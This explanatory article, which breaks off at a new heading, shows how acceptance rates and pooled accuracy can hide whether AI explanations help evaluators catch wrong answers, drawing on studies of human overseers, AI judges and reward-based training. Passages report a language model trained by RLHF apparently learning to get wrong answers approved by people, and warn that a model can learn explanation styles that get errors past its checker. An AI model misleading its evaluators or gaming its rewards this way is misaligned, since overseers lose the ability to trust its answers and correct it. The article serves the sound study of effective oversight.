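# Measuring whether explanations help evaluators tell right AI answers from wrong ones

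## What an explanation can change in an evaluator's verdicts

An evaluator is a person or AI model that accepts or rejects an AI system's answer, which may be a reply to a question, a program or a recommended decision. Many systems supply an explanation with the answer, such as a written justification, a trace of the reasoning or a highlighted passage in a source document. The explanation is meant to help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Sometimes it does, but sometimes it only leads them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Counting how often evaluators agree with the system can't distinguish these two results.

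Some verdicts settle a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who checks the output of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head, and who changes the report when the output looks inaccurate. The paper cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for this kind of human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Other verdicts are used to score a system, as when a tester shows evaluators a few hundred answers and reports the share they accept. Developers can also use verdicts to train a model, by rewarding it for each accepted answer so that it produces more answers like it.

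### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An evaluator can accept or reject an answer that is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The evaluator succeeds by accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a paper on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the two failures "over-reliance" (accepting incorrect advice) and "under-reliance" (rejecting correct advice).

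Two rates are enough to describe how an evaluator treats correct and wrong answers. The correct-acceptance rate, H, is the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The corresponding rejection rates are 1 − H and 1 − F. In signal detection theory, H is called the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate.

Discrimination is how well the verdicts separate correct answers from wrong ones. A perfect evaluator has H = 1 and F = 0. An evaluator who accepts everything (H = 1, F = 1) does not discriminate at all, and neither does one who tosses a coin (H and F both about one half).

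The base rate, p, is the share of answers in the test set that are correct. It belongs to the test set and not to the evaluator. The agreement rate is the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts, and it mixes everything together:

agreement rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

An invented example shows the effect of this mixing. An AI system produces 200 answers, 100 correct and 100 wrong, so the base rate is 0.5. An evaluator who sees only the answers accepts 70 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The evaluator then judges comparable sets of answers with three styles of explanation, A, B and C.

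| Condition | Correct answers accepted (of 100) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | H − F | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 40 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Explanation A | 80 | 30 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Explanation B | 80 | 52 | 0.28 | 66% |
| Explanation C | 58 | 28 | 0.30 | 43% |

Explanation A helps because it leads the evaluator to accept ten more correct answers and ten fewer wrong ones. The agreement rate stays the same because the evaluator still accepts the same number of answers in total.

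With explanation B, the evaluator accepts the same 80 correct answers as with A, so a study that tested only correct answers would rate A and B equally good. But acceptance of wrong answers also rises, from 40 to 52. Agreement rises by 11 points, but the evaluator gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, a pattern called blanket acceptance.

Explanation C has the opposite effect, blanket suspicion. The evaluator lets through 12 fewer wrong answers and pays for it with 12 fewer correct ones. Agreement falls by 12 points, and discrimination is again where it started. (The gap H − F is slightly smaller under B than without an explanation, 0.28 against 0.30, but sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of discrimination, comes out almost the same for both.)

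The agreement rate rises under B, falls under C, and stays flat under A, the only one of the three explanations that helps evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones. A tester who used the share of accepted answers as the system's score would report 55%, 55%, 66% and 43%, although the system is right half the time in every row.

The agreement rate can also change when the evaluator has not. If the test set held 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the evaluator without any explanation would accept 126 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones, an agreement rate of 67%. That is higher than B's 66% entirely because of the share of correct answers in the test set.

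Raees and Papangelis add another reason to distrust agreement as a measure. When evaluators could have answered the question alone, their agreement with the AI may mean only that both happened to reach the same view. The review covers 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It leaves out several others that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched their decision.

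A general shift toward accepting or rejecting answers may help. An evaluator who rejects far too many correct answers may do better by accepting more of everything, and some blanket suspicion may be welcome where a wrong answer can injure a patient. But telling evaluators to be more lenient or more strict could produce the same shift without an explanation. To support a claim that an explanation carries usable information about whether an answer is right, a developer has to show that it improves discrimination, the evaluator's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

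### When the verdicts become rewards

The difference matters more once developers use the verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the second. In other training setups, an AI judge or an automatic checker supplies the verdicts directly. Both methods reward accepted answers, whether or not they are correct. Under explanation B in the table, 52 wrong answers earn a reward, up from 40.

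Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what imperfect verdicts do to learning. They analysed a common training method in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. Because each answer competes only with its own group, any reward that all the answers share cancels out. Correct answers earn H on average and wrong answers earn F, so the direction of learning depends on the gap H − F, known to statisticians as Youden's index. Writing w for the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their equation for how w changes during training is

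dw/dt = −η × (H − F)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If H is larger than F, wrong answers become rarer. If the two are equal, the model drifts without systematically improving. If F is larger, training makes the model worse. The agreement rate enters the formula only through σ, which equals √(q(1 − q)) when the evaluator accepts a share q of the answers.

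With the invented rates and a model that is wrong half the time, explanation A speeds up learning by two thirds compared with no explanation, B slows it by about 2%, and C speeds it up by less than 1%. But the average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.66 under B and does not change under A, so a developer who looked only at average reward would pick the wrong explanation.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. But they assume in their analysis that the checker's errors are random among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. This assumption is doubtful for explanations, because the model being trained often writes the explanation too and can learn which kind gets approved.

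The effect of faulty verdicts on training depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verdicts in training and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger are worse because they can stall progress or make performance collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. An explanation style that gets wrong answers past the evaluator would cause errors of this second kind. Training could make that style more common, and a value of F measured before training would then be too low. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about checks on fixed sets of outputs, but note that nobody has yet measured the size of the understatement directly during training.

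Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF has already had this effect on human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After RLHF with a reward model built from general user preferences, approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 points, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

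Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that, in their view, made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 figures still fairly illustrate how the harm would appear in the rates, with F rising while the system gets no better, but they are weak evidence that standard training causes it.

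### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists faced this problem in hearing tests long before it came up with AI. A listener who reports a faint tone on every trial catches every tone, but the experimenter learns nothing about the listener's hearing. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a standard 1966 book, treats each judgment as a decision based on noisy evidence. Trials with a tone produce stronger evidence on average than trials without one, but the two ranges overlap. The listener picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. Performance can therefore change because the two ranges move further apart or because the criterion moves.

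When an evaluator judges AI answers, a correct answer corresponds to the tone, and the evidence is how well supported an answer seems. An explanation that quotes a checkable line from a source might widen the gap in evidence between correct and wrong answers, because the line holds up for correct answers and often fails for wrong ones. That would produce a pattern like A's. A fluent, confident paragraph might instead make every answer seem a little better supported, or make the evaluator content with less support. A researcher cannot tell from verdicts alone which of these two changes led to blanket acceptance, because verdicts depend only on where the criterion lies relative to the evidence. The distinction hardly matters for a study of whether the explanation helps, because discrimination stays the same in both cases.

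Engineers took up the theory to study how operators respond to automated alarms in cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the alarm and the operator as one detection system, in which each receives noisy information that partly overlaps with the other's. Engineers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and the operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator uses the alarm. Similarly, how good an explanation looks in isolation does not determine how an evaluator will use it.

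Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* later divided the operator's response further, into compliance and reliance. An operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds, and relies on the system by carrying on when it doesn't. In research on AI advice, "reliance" has since taken on the broader meaning of accepting advice in general, which is how Raees and Papangelis use it.

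Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the framework to AI oversight. They argued that oversight works only if people can reliably detect a system's errors, and proposed separating sensitivity (how well people detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report one given the evidence they perceive). They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can say which outputs are errors.

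Langer and colleagues treat the error as the signal, whereas H and F are defined with the correct answer as the signal. They count the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit, so their hit rate equals 1 − F. Their false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that people reject, which equals 1 − H. Sensitivity is the same under either convention, but the criterion changes sign. An overseer who is quick to report errors is, in the terms of the table above, an evaluator who demands a lot of support before accepting an answer.

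## How pooled accuracy hides harm done by explanations

The agreement rate doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so most researchers also use pooled accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies used accuracy, more than used any other objective measure. Pooled accuracy improves on the agreement rate because accepting a wrong answer counts against the evaluator. But it combines changes in H and F into a single number, and the weight each one gets depends on how often the AI is right.

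### The formula and its break-even ratio

Accepted correct answers make up p × H of all verdicts, and rejected wrong answers make up (1 − p) × (1 − F). Together they give

pooled accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Adding an explanation can move H and F but not p, because the answers themselves stay the same. If H changes by ΔH and F by ΔF, then

change in pooled accuracy = p × ΔH − (1 − p) × ΔF

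Pooled accuracy stays level when the change in acceptance of wrong answers (ΔF) is p/(1 − p) times the change in acceptance of correct answers (ΔH), where p is the share of answers that are correct. This ratio is 1 when half the answers are correct, 3 when three quarters are, and 9 when nine tenths are. At p = 0.75, an explanation that raises acceptance of correct answers by 5 points can raise acceptance of wrong answers by up to 15 points before pooled accuracy falls.

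With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, pooled accuracy for the invented explanations in the previous section is 75% with A, 64% with B and 65% with C, compared with 65% without an explanation. This ranking is fair because at p = 0.5 pooled accuracy equals one half plus half the gap H − F. If 90% of the answers are correct and the evaluator's rates stay the same, accuracy is 69% without an explanation, 79% with A, 77% with B and 59% with C. B now scores almost as high as A without improving discrimination, and C scores well below no explanation even though it does not reduce discrimination.

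If an AI is right more than half the time, following it more often raises expected accuracy, even if people cannot tell its good advice from its bad advice. When a share p of the AI's answers are right, an evaluator who accepts x percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers gains (2p − 1) × x points of accuracy, which is half of x at p = 0.75. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for not judging an intervention by accuracy alone. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier conference paper by the same group, makes the same point and also shows that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy while shifting people's reliance on the AI in opposite directions.

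Two explanation styles can produce the same accuracy even if one leads evaluators to accept more wrong answers and the other leads them to accept fewer. Suppose an AI gives 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, and an evaluator accepts 49 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 67%. With one explanation style, the evaluator accepts 56 correct and 15 wrong answers. With another, the evaluator accepts 49 correct and 8 wrong answers. Accuracy is 71% with either style.

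### The used-car experiment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. The participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or assessed a used car before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. The listings came from mobile.de, a German car marketplace. Three car experts determined the right answer for each listing without seeing the site's price rating or the AI's advice.

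The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. For each listing, the researchers queried it once with the photographs and price, once with the technical specifications and price, and once with all three. Each query returned a verdict of "reasonable" or "overpriced" and an explanation of one or two sentences. Every participant saw the combined verdict, which was based on all the information. Sixty people saw only that verdict, 60 also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, 60 also saw explanations, and 60 saw both additions.

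The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right on exactly 75% of them. They kept this rate the same whether the photograph and specification verdicts matched or conflicted, so a match did not indicate whether the combined verdict was right. Each participant judged 16 listings, 12 with correct advice and 4 with wrong advice, and spent at least 20 seconds on each. The advice was on the screen from the start, and participants never learned whether they had judged correctly. With only two possible verdicts, a participant either gave the same verdict as the AI (acceptance) or the opposite one (rejection, which the paper calls overriding).

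The rates below come from the shares of the four outcomes that Mishra and colleagues report for each group.

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

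Accuracy rises from each row to the next, by 5.1 points from top to bottom. People also accepted wrong advice more often in every other row than in the first. Overall acceptance rose by about 9 points between the top and bottom rows, and at p = 0.75 a uniform rise of that size would have added about 4.6 points of accuracy on its own. The researchers make the same comparison on a graph of H against the rejection rate for wrong advice. On that graph, a uniform increase in acceptance has a slope of −1, and a line of constant accuracy has a slope of −3, which is the break-even ratio with its sign reversed. The observed slope was −0.88, close to the −1 expected if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

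The researchers compared the 120 people who saw explanations with the 120 who didn't. Explanations raised pooled accuracy from 62.4% to 65.4%, and the gain passed the preregistered significance test. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice (F) also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but this change was not statistically significant. Each group gave 1,920 verdicts. People with explanations accepted 67 more pieces of correct advice and 11 more pieces of wrong advice, for a net gain of 56 right decisions.

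The change in acceptance was significant for correct advice but not for wrong advice. This does not establish that the two effects differ, especially when there were only a third as many verdicts on wrong advice. A direct test of whether explanations changed acceptance by different amounts for correct and wrong advice found no significant difference. Mishra and colleagues explicitly warn against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Later in the paper, however, they call the effect of explanations "more targeted" than that of the separate verdicts, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The gap H − F rose by a little over 2 points, which is compatible with a small real improvement or with none.

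The separate verdicts did clearer harm. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and both changes were significant. The rise in H adds 3.7 points to accuracy and the rise in F subtracts 1.5, for a net gain of 2.2 points, which was not significant. A reader who saw only the accuracy result would conclude that the display had no detectable effect, even though it made people accept more correct advice and miss more errors.

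The harm was concentrated in the listings where the photograph and specification verdicts matched. When participants could see the match, H rose from 70.8% to 80.0% and F rose from 62.5% to 75.0%, meaning that they accepted three quarters of the wrong advice. Pooled accuracy on these listings still rose by 3.8 points. When the verdicts conflicted, showing this to participants had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that people took the match as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

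Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations didn't help people find errors because the text described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. The design may also have contributed, because the instructions for the combined explanation prohibited language of contrast or conflict so that it would not reveal disagreement between the photographs and the specifications. The explanation therefore could not mention, for example, that the car looked worn for its mileage, which might have been a reason to doubt the verdict. The experiment tested short arguments in favour of the AI's verdict, and an explanation that set out the evidence on both sides might do better.

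### When "appropriate reliance" means accuracy

Mishra and colleagues call their main outcome "appropriate reliance", and they count a participant's reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is correct. This makes sense for a single listing, because with two possible verdicts a person can only be right by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. Averaged over all listings, though, the measure equals pooled accuracy, as the researchers say in their methods description.

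A participant who accepted all 16 recommendations without looking at a single car would score 75% on this measure of appropriate reliance, well above the 66.9% of the best group, while accepting every wrong recommendation. A higher score therefore doesn't show that people became better at knowing when to follow the AI. Many readers would still conclude this from the measure's name and from the support for the hypothesis that explanations increase appropriate reliance.

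This usage is common. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took a "traditional view", which counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance. Other researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean discrimination itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids the confusion by defining reliance only as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It treats the difficulty of telling cases apart as a separate problem, and estimates the loss from each problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. When a paper uses the older vocabulary, it is worth checking how it scores a single case. If every correct final decision counts as appropriate and the score is an average over all cases, the measure is pooled accuracy, with the same weaknesses.

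### The same people with a less accurate AI

The researchers chose the 75% figure by picking three listings with correct advice for every one with wrong advice. With a different mix, the same behaviour would have produced a different headline result. The table keeps H and F at their measured values and changes only the base rate.

| Share of advice that is correct (p) | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change |
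|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (as tested) | 62.4% | 65.4% | about +3 points |
| 50% | 55.0% | 56.2% | about +1 point |
| 25% | 47.5% | 46.9% | about −½ point |

At p = 0.50 the gain shrinks to less than half its size, and at p = 0.25 it becomes a small loss. The gain turns into a loss when about a third of the advice is correct, because F rose about half as much as H. For the separate verdicts this happens at a much higher p, about 0.55. Their gain of 2.2 points would become a loss of about half a point if half the advice were correct, and a loss of more than 3 points if a quarter were correct.

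This recalculation assumes that H and F would stay the same if the AI were right less often, and they might not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. People who noticed that most of the advice was bad would probably accept less of it, with or without explanations. Participants in this experiment had little chance to notice, because they got no feedback and saw only 16 listings. The assumption is riskier for a system that people use every day. A test set with more wrong answers may also contain wrong answers that are easier or harder to spot.

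Even so, the calculation is a useful check on any reported gain. If the sign of the gain depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, a developer cannot assume the result holds for a different mix. Test sets vary in this mix. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that judge answers to questions about images, used 84 correct answers and 96 wrong ones, so p was about 0.47. When the judges saw plausible explanations, their pooled accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average, while their rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by more than 12 points.

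### Why other single numbers fail

If accuracy can mislead, one might look for a better summary. Researchers have tried several, and each fails in its own way.

The agreement rate is the weakest measure, and even combined with the AI's accuracy, it doesn't show whether people can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, works through the case of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy is 100% if they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33.3%, the lowest possible at that agreement rate, if every recommendation they reject is correct. The range of possible accuracies narrows as people follow the AI more often, because they reject fewer recommendations, and at full agreement their accuracy equals the AI's.

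Precision among rejections is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. It ignores the wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, even though it seems to measure how well an overseer does its job. Cai and colleagues give the example of a judge that rejects only two answers, both of them wrong. Its precision is 100%, even though it missed nearly every error in the set. If a judge seldom rejects anything, a few verdicts can change its precision a lot, and if it never rejects anything, its precision is undefined.

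The used-car figures are a real example of this failure. Without explanations, people rejected 625 recommendations, of which 192 were wrong, a precision of 31%. With explanations, they rejected 547, of which 181 were wrong, a precision of 33%. Precision rose even though people caught fewer errors. The separate verdicts also raised precision by about half a percentage point, while significantly reducing the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

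Precision also depends on the base rate. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, three in four of the AI's recommendations were correct, so a person who rejected advice at random would have introduced three errors for every one corrected. The participants did somewhat better than that, though the paper notes that their rejections were still more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If half the advice had been correct, with the same H and F, more than half of their rejections would have been right.

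The flip rate is the share of initially rejected wrong answers that an evaluator accepts after seeing an explanation. Computing it requires two verdicts from the same evaluator on each answer, one without the explanation and one with it. As Cai and colleagues point out, the denominator depends on how many wrong answers the evaluator rejected at first. An evaluator that rejected 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them has a flip rate of 50%. So does one that rejected 4 and then accepts 2, although the explanations let through twenty times as many errors in the first case. If the evaluator rejected no wrong answers at first, the flip rate is undefined.

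The flip rate leaves out flips from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it. Suppose an evaluator rejects 60 of 100 wrong answers without an explanation. With one, it accepts 20 of those 60 but rejects 20 of the 40 it had accepted before. The flip rate is 33%, yet F is 40% both times. An evaluator whose verdicts vary at random from one showing to the next would produce some flips even if the explanation had no effect. The flip rate also doesn't cover correct answers, so it cannot be used to distinguish an explanation that makes the evaluator more likely to accept any answer from one that misleads it specifically about wrong answers.

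Eight of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis report a related number, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's advice. It counts switches to correct answers and switches to wrong ones together. The used-car experiment has neither a flip rate nor a switch fraction because each participant judged each listing only once.

### The minimum report

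Cai and colleagues conclude that evaluations should report judgments on correct and incorrect answers separately. A study of explanations should therefore report at least five numbers: H and F without the explanation, H and F with it, and the base rate p.

| p = 0.75 | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% |

A reader can use these five numbers to compute the agreement rate, pooled accuracy, precision among rejections, and what accuracy would be at another base rate if H and F stayed the same. Computing the flip rate also requires the paired verdicts.

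Sometimes a reader can also work backwards. If a paper gives only the agreement rate, the pooled accuracy of the verdicts and p, then

H = (agreement rate + pooled accuracy − (1 − p)) / 2p

F = (agreement rate − pooled accuracy + (1 − p)) / 2(1 − p)

For the people without explanations, an agreement rate of 67.4% and an accuracy of 62.4% imply that H is about 70% and F is about 60%. This calculation works when the published accuracy refers to accept-or-reject verdicts or to final decisions between two options. With more than two options, a person can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so final-decision accuracy no longer determines H and F.

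## Designing a study that can separate the two effects

Comparing H and F with and without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect only if nothing else differs between the conditions. The study also needs enough verdicts on wrong answers to detect a change in F. Researchers have to settle most of this before collecting data, because later analysis can't make up for mismatched answers or too few wrong ones.

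### Keep the answers the same

Evaluators should judge the same answers with and without the explanation. A language model that reasons first may give a different answer from the one it would give directly. If answers are generated separately for each condition, the two sets may differ in how many answers are right and how easy the mistakes are to spot. A researcher can avoid this by generating each answer once, with its explanation, and deleting the explanation for the comparison condition.

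In Cai and colleagues' test of AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, answered each question about an image once and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the text beside the answer. Judges saw no added text, the original reasoning, a separately written justification, or a version rewritten to be persuasive.

Even when two conditions have the same share of correct AI answers, the wrong answers can be harder to spot in one than in the other. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Every condition with AI support had six correct and four wrong predictions. But the predictions with written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while those with displayed probabilities came from a different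 model, DCNet. When the prediction was wrong, people found the right answer 16.2% of the time with written explanations and 37.5% of the time with probabilities. The explanations may have made errors harder to spot, or Claude's errors may already have been harder to spot than DCNet's. A later experiment, using logic questions from the US law school admission test, removed this problem by taking all the predictions from one model.

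An AI judge can assess the same answer twice without remembering the first time, as long as each assessment is a separate call. People do remember, so a study of human evaluators needs a different design. It can show the same answers to separate groups, as Mishra and colleagues did with used-car listings. Or it can have each person judge half the answers with explanations and half without, and swap the halves for every second person. This second design removes most of the differences between people from the comparison, but someone who has just read ten explanations may judge the next answer without one differently.

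### Include enough wrong answers

The used-car experiment shows how little a study can reveal about errors when most of the advice is correct. The people with explanations gave 1,440 verdicts on correct advice but only 480 on wrong advice, and so did the people without. If every verdict were independent, the standard error of a difference between the groups would be

SE = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n )

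where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rates and n is the number of verdicts in each group. For the fall in rejection of wrong advice from 40.0% to 37.7%, with n = 480, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 6.2 points either side.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per group | 1,440 | 480 |
| Change in acceptance with explanations | +4.7 points | +2.3 points |
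| 95% interval, before allowing for clustering | +1.4 to +7.9 | −3.9 to +8.5 |

Rejection of wrong advice could therefore have fallen by about 8 points or risen by about 4. A fall of 8 points would mean people missed roughly one more error in every twelve. The non-significant result is not evidence that explanations were harmless. Mishra and colleagues also calculate an interval with a statistical model that allows for differences between listings. That interval is about as wide, and corresponds to a rejection rate of roughly 32% to 44% with explanations, compared with 40% without.

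A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change in F of about 9 points. Detecting a 5-point rise from 60% with the same probability would take nearly 1,500 verdicts on wrong answers in each group, and a 2.3-point rise would take about 7,000. The researchers calculate that their experiment could reliably detect effects as small as 3.7 points, but that figure is for pooled accuracy, which uses all 1,920 verdicts per group. They treat smaller measured effects as bounds on the size of the true effect and "not evidence of absence".

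A researcher studying explanations should simulate the verdicts on wrong answers and choose a sample large enough to measure F. Simulation is a good method because it can include differences between people and between questions. Researchers often plan studies around the total number of right verdicts instead. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study of people checking answers from an untrusted model, used simulations to choose a sample of 106 people, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting four more right verdicts out of 48.

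Cohen and colleagues had only 80 verdicts on wrong predictions in each condition, from 20 people who each judged four. Their test across the conditions with AI support was not significant (p = 0.055), even with a gap as large as 16.2% versus 37.5%.

A study's wrong answers can be a model's natural mistakes or errors invented on purpose. Natural mistakes are closer to the errors evaluators will see in practice, but a capable model makes few of them on easy questions. The wrong answers in Cai and colleagues' main set were natural mistakes, but for 70 easy questions they had a model invent a plausible wrong answer and an argument for it. Researchers should report results for the two kinds separately, because invented errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

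Mistakes in the answer key also matter. If a share m of the answers marked correct are really wrong, and the same share of those marked wrong are really correct, then

measured H − F = (1 − 2m) × true H − F

Four people checked a sample of Cai and colleagues' items, and a majority confirmed the reference answer for 93.2% of the usable items. If the labels on the other 6.8% were all reversed, the measured gap would be about 14% too small. The true error is probably smaller, because an answer that doesn't match a faulty reference answer can still be wrong.

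### Choose the mix and decide what to tell evaluators

For a fixed number of verdicts, splitting them evenly between correct and wrong answers gives about equal precision for H and F. If the used-car researchers had done this with their 1,920 verdicts per group, the interval for the change in F would have narrowed from ±6.2 to ±4.4 points, while the interval for the change in H would have widened from ±3.3 to ±4.0. The interval for the change in the gap H − F would have narrowed from ±7.0 to ±5.9.

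The drawback of making half the answers wrong is that people who keep finding mistakes will probably check more carefully than they would with an AI that is nearly always right. F would then be lower than in normal use. Recchia and colleagues raise this problem about experiments in which an untrusted model argues for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. These experiments detect effects on right and wrong answers equally well, but they can't test whether people defer to a model because they know it is usually right.

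A realistic mix avoids the problem but requires many more verdicts. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a researcher needs 9,600 verdicts per group to get 960 on wrong answers. One compromise is to run the main comparison on a balanced set and give a smaller group a realistic mix. If H and F without explanations are similar in both groups, the balanced set has probably not made people much more suspicious. The problem doesn't arise for an AI judge that sees one answer per call, because it has no information about the rest of the set.

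People also form expectations from what the researcher tells them. Cohen and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants who are told nothing will make their own guess, which the researcher can ask for before the first trial. The instructions should be identical in every condition and included in the paper.

The kinds of answers in a set can change how people treat the AI, even when the share of correct answers stays the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from their symptoms. Participants chose a diagnosis, saw an AI tool's advice and could then change their answer. They did this for 60 patients with each of two tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of the three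 diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, and did not tell participants about the difference. They selected 30 correct and 30 wrong predictions for each tool, so both were right half the time.

| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first diagnosis (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first diagnosis against wrong advice (RSR) | 58% | 75% |

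People followed the tool trained on dengue-heavy data much less than the other tool, even when it was right. von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed its systematic errors and stopped relying on it. The instructions may also have contributed. They described dengue as very rare in Europe, but the cases chosen for this tool included far more dengue than those for the other. A person who took the instructions seriously had good grounds to reject a dengue diagnosis, even a correct one.

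Both tools were right half the time, so the experiment cannot show whether a balanced set makes people more suspicious than a realistic one. It does show that the content of the answers also needs balancing. Mishra and colleagues did this by choosing listings so that "reasonable" and "overpriced" verdicts were each right 75% of the time, which meant participants could not do better just by distrusting one verdict.

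### Add control texts

If evaluators accept more answers when an explanation appears, they may have found its content convincing, or they may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Control texts help to distinguish these possibilities. A text with no specific content tests the effect of presence. If it raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, the content probably has little effect. An explanation borrowed from another item tests whether evaluators notice that it is unrelated to the answer. If acceptance rises with this text too, they are probably not reading closely.

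Cai and colleagues used both empty and borrowed text. The empty text mentioned "key visual elements" and the image's spatial arrangement without naming anything in the image. The borrowed text was the reasoning for another item from the same field. For a question about which country had the second-lowest GDP, for example, the borrowed reasoning described the burden of disease in Tajikistan.

They also checked that the controls lacked relevant support. A language model trained to judge whether one text supports another gave the empty text an average support score of 0.002 and the borrowed text 0.032, compared with 0.49 to 0.70 for the real explanations. Human raters scored how well each text read as reasoning for the answer, and the controls averaged about 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the real explanations they rated.

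However, the empty text was written at about the reading level of a university graduate, while the real explanations were at about the level of a 15- to 17-year-old. Human raters also found the empty text less readable. Its conclusion was stated with only "moderate confidence", which might make a judge more cautious. A better empty control would match the real explanations in length, reading level and stated confidence.

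The borrowed text is not a neutral baseline either, because an attentive evaluator may take irrelevant reasoning as a sign that the system is confused and reject the answer. Cai and colleagues' judges became much more likely to reject answers with borrowed texts, so they were evidently responding to the content.

Mishra and colleagues didn't include a control group that saw uninformative explanations, so their experiment can't show whether any two sentences beside the verdict would have raised acceptance as much. They do cite earlier work in which placebo explanations raised trust.

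### Decide whether to ask for a first judgment

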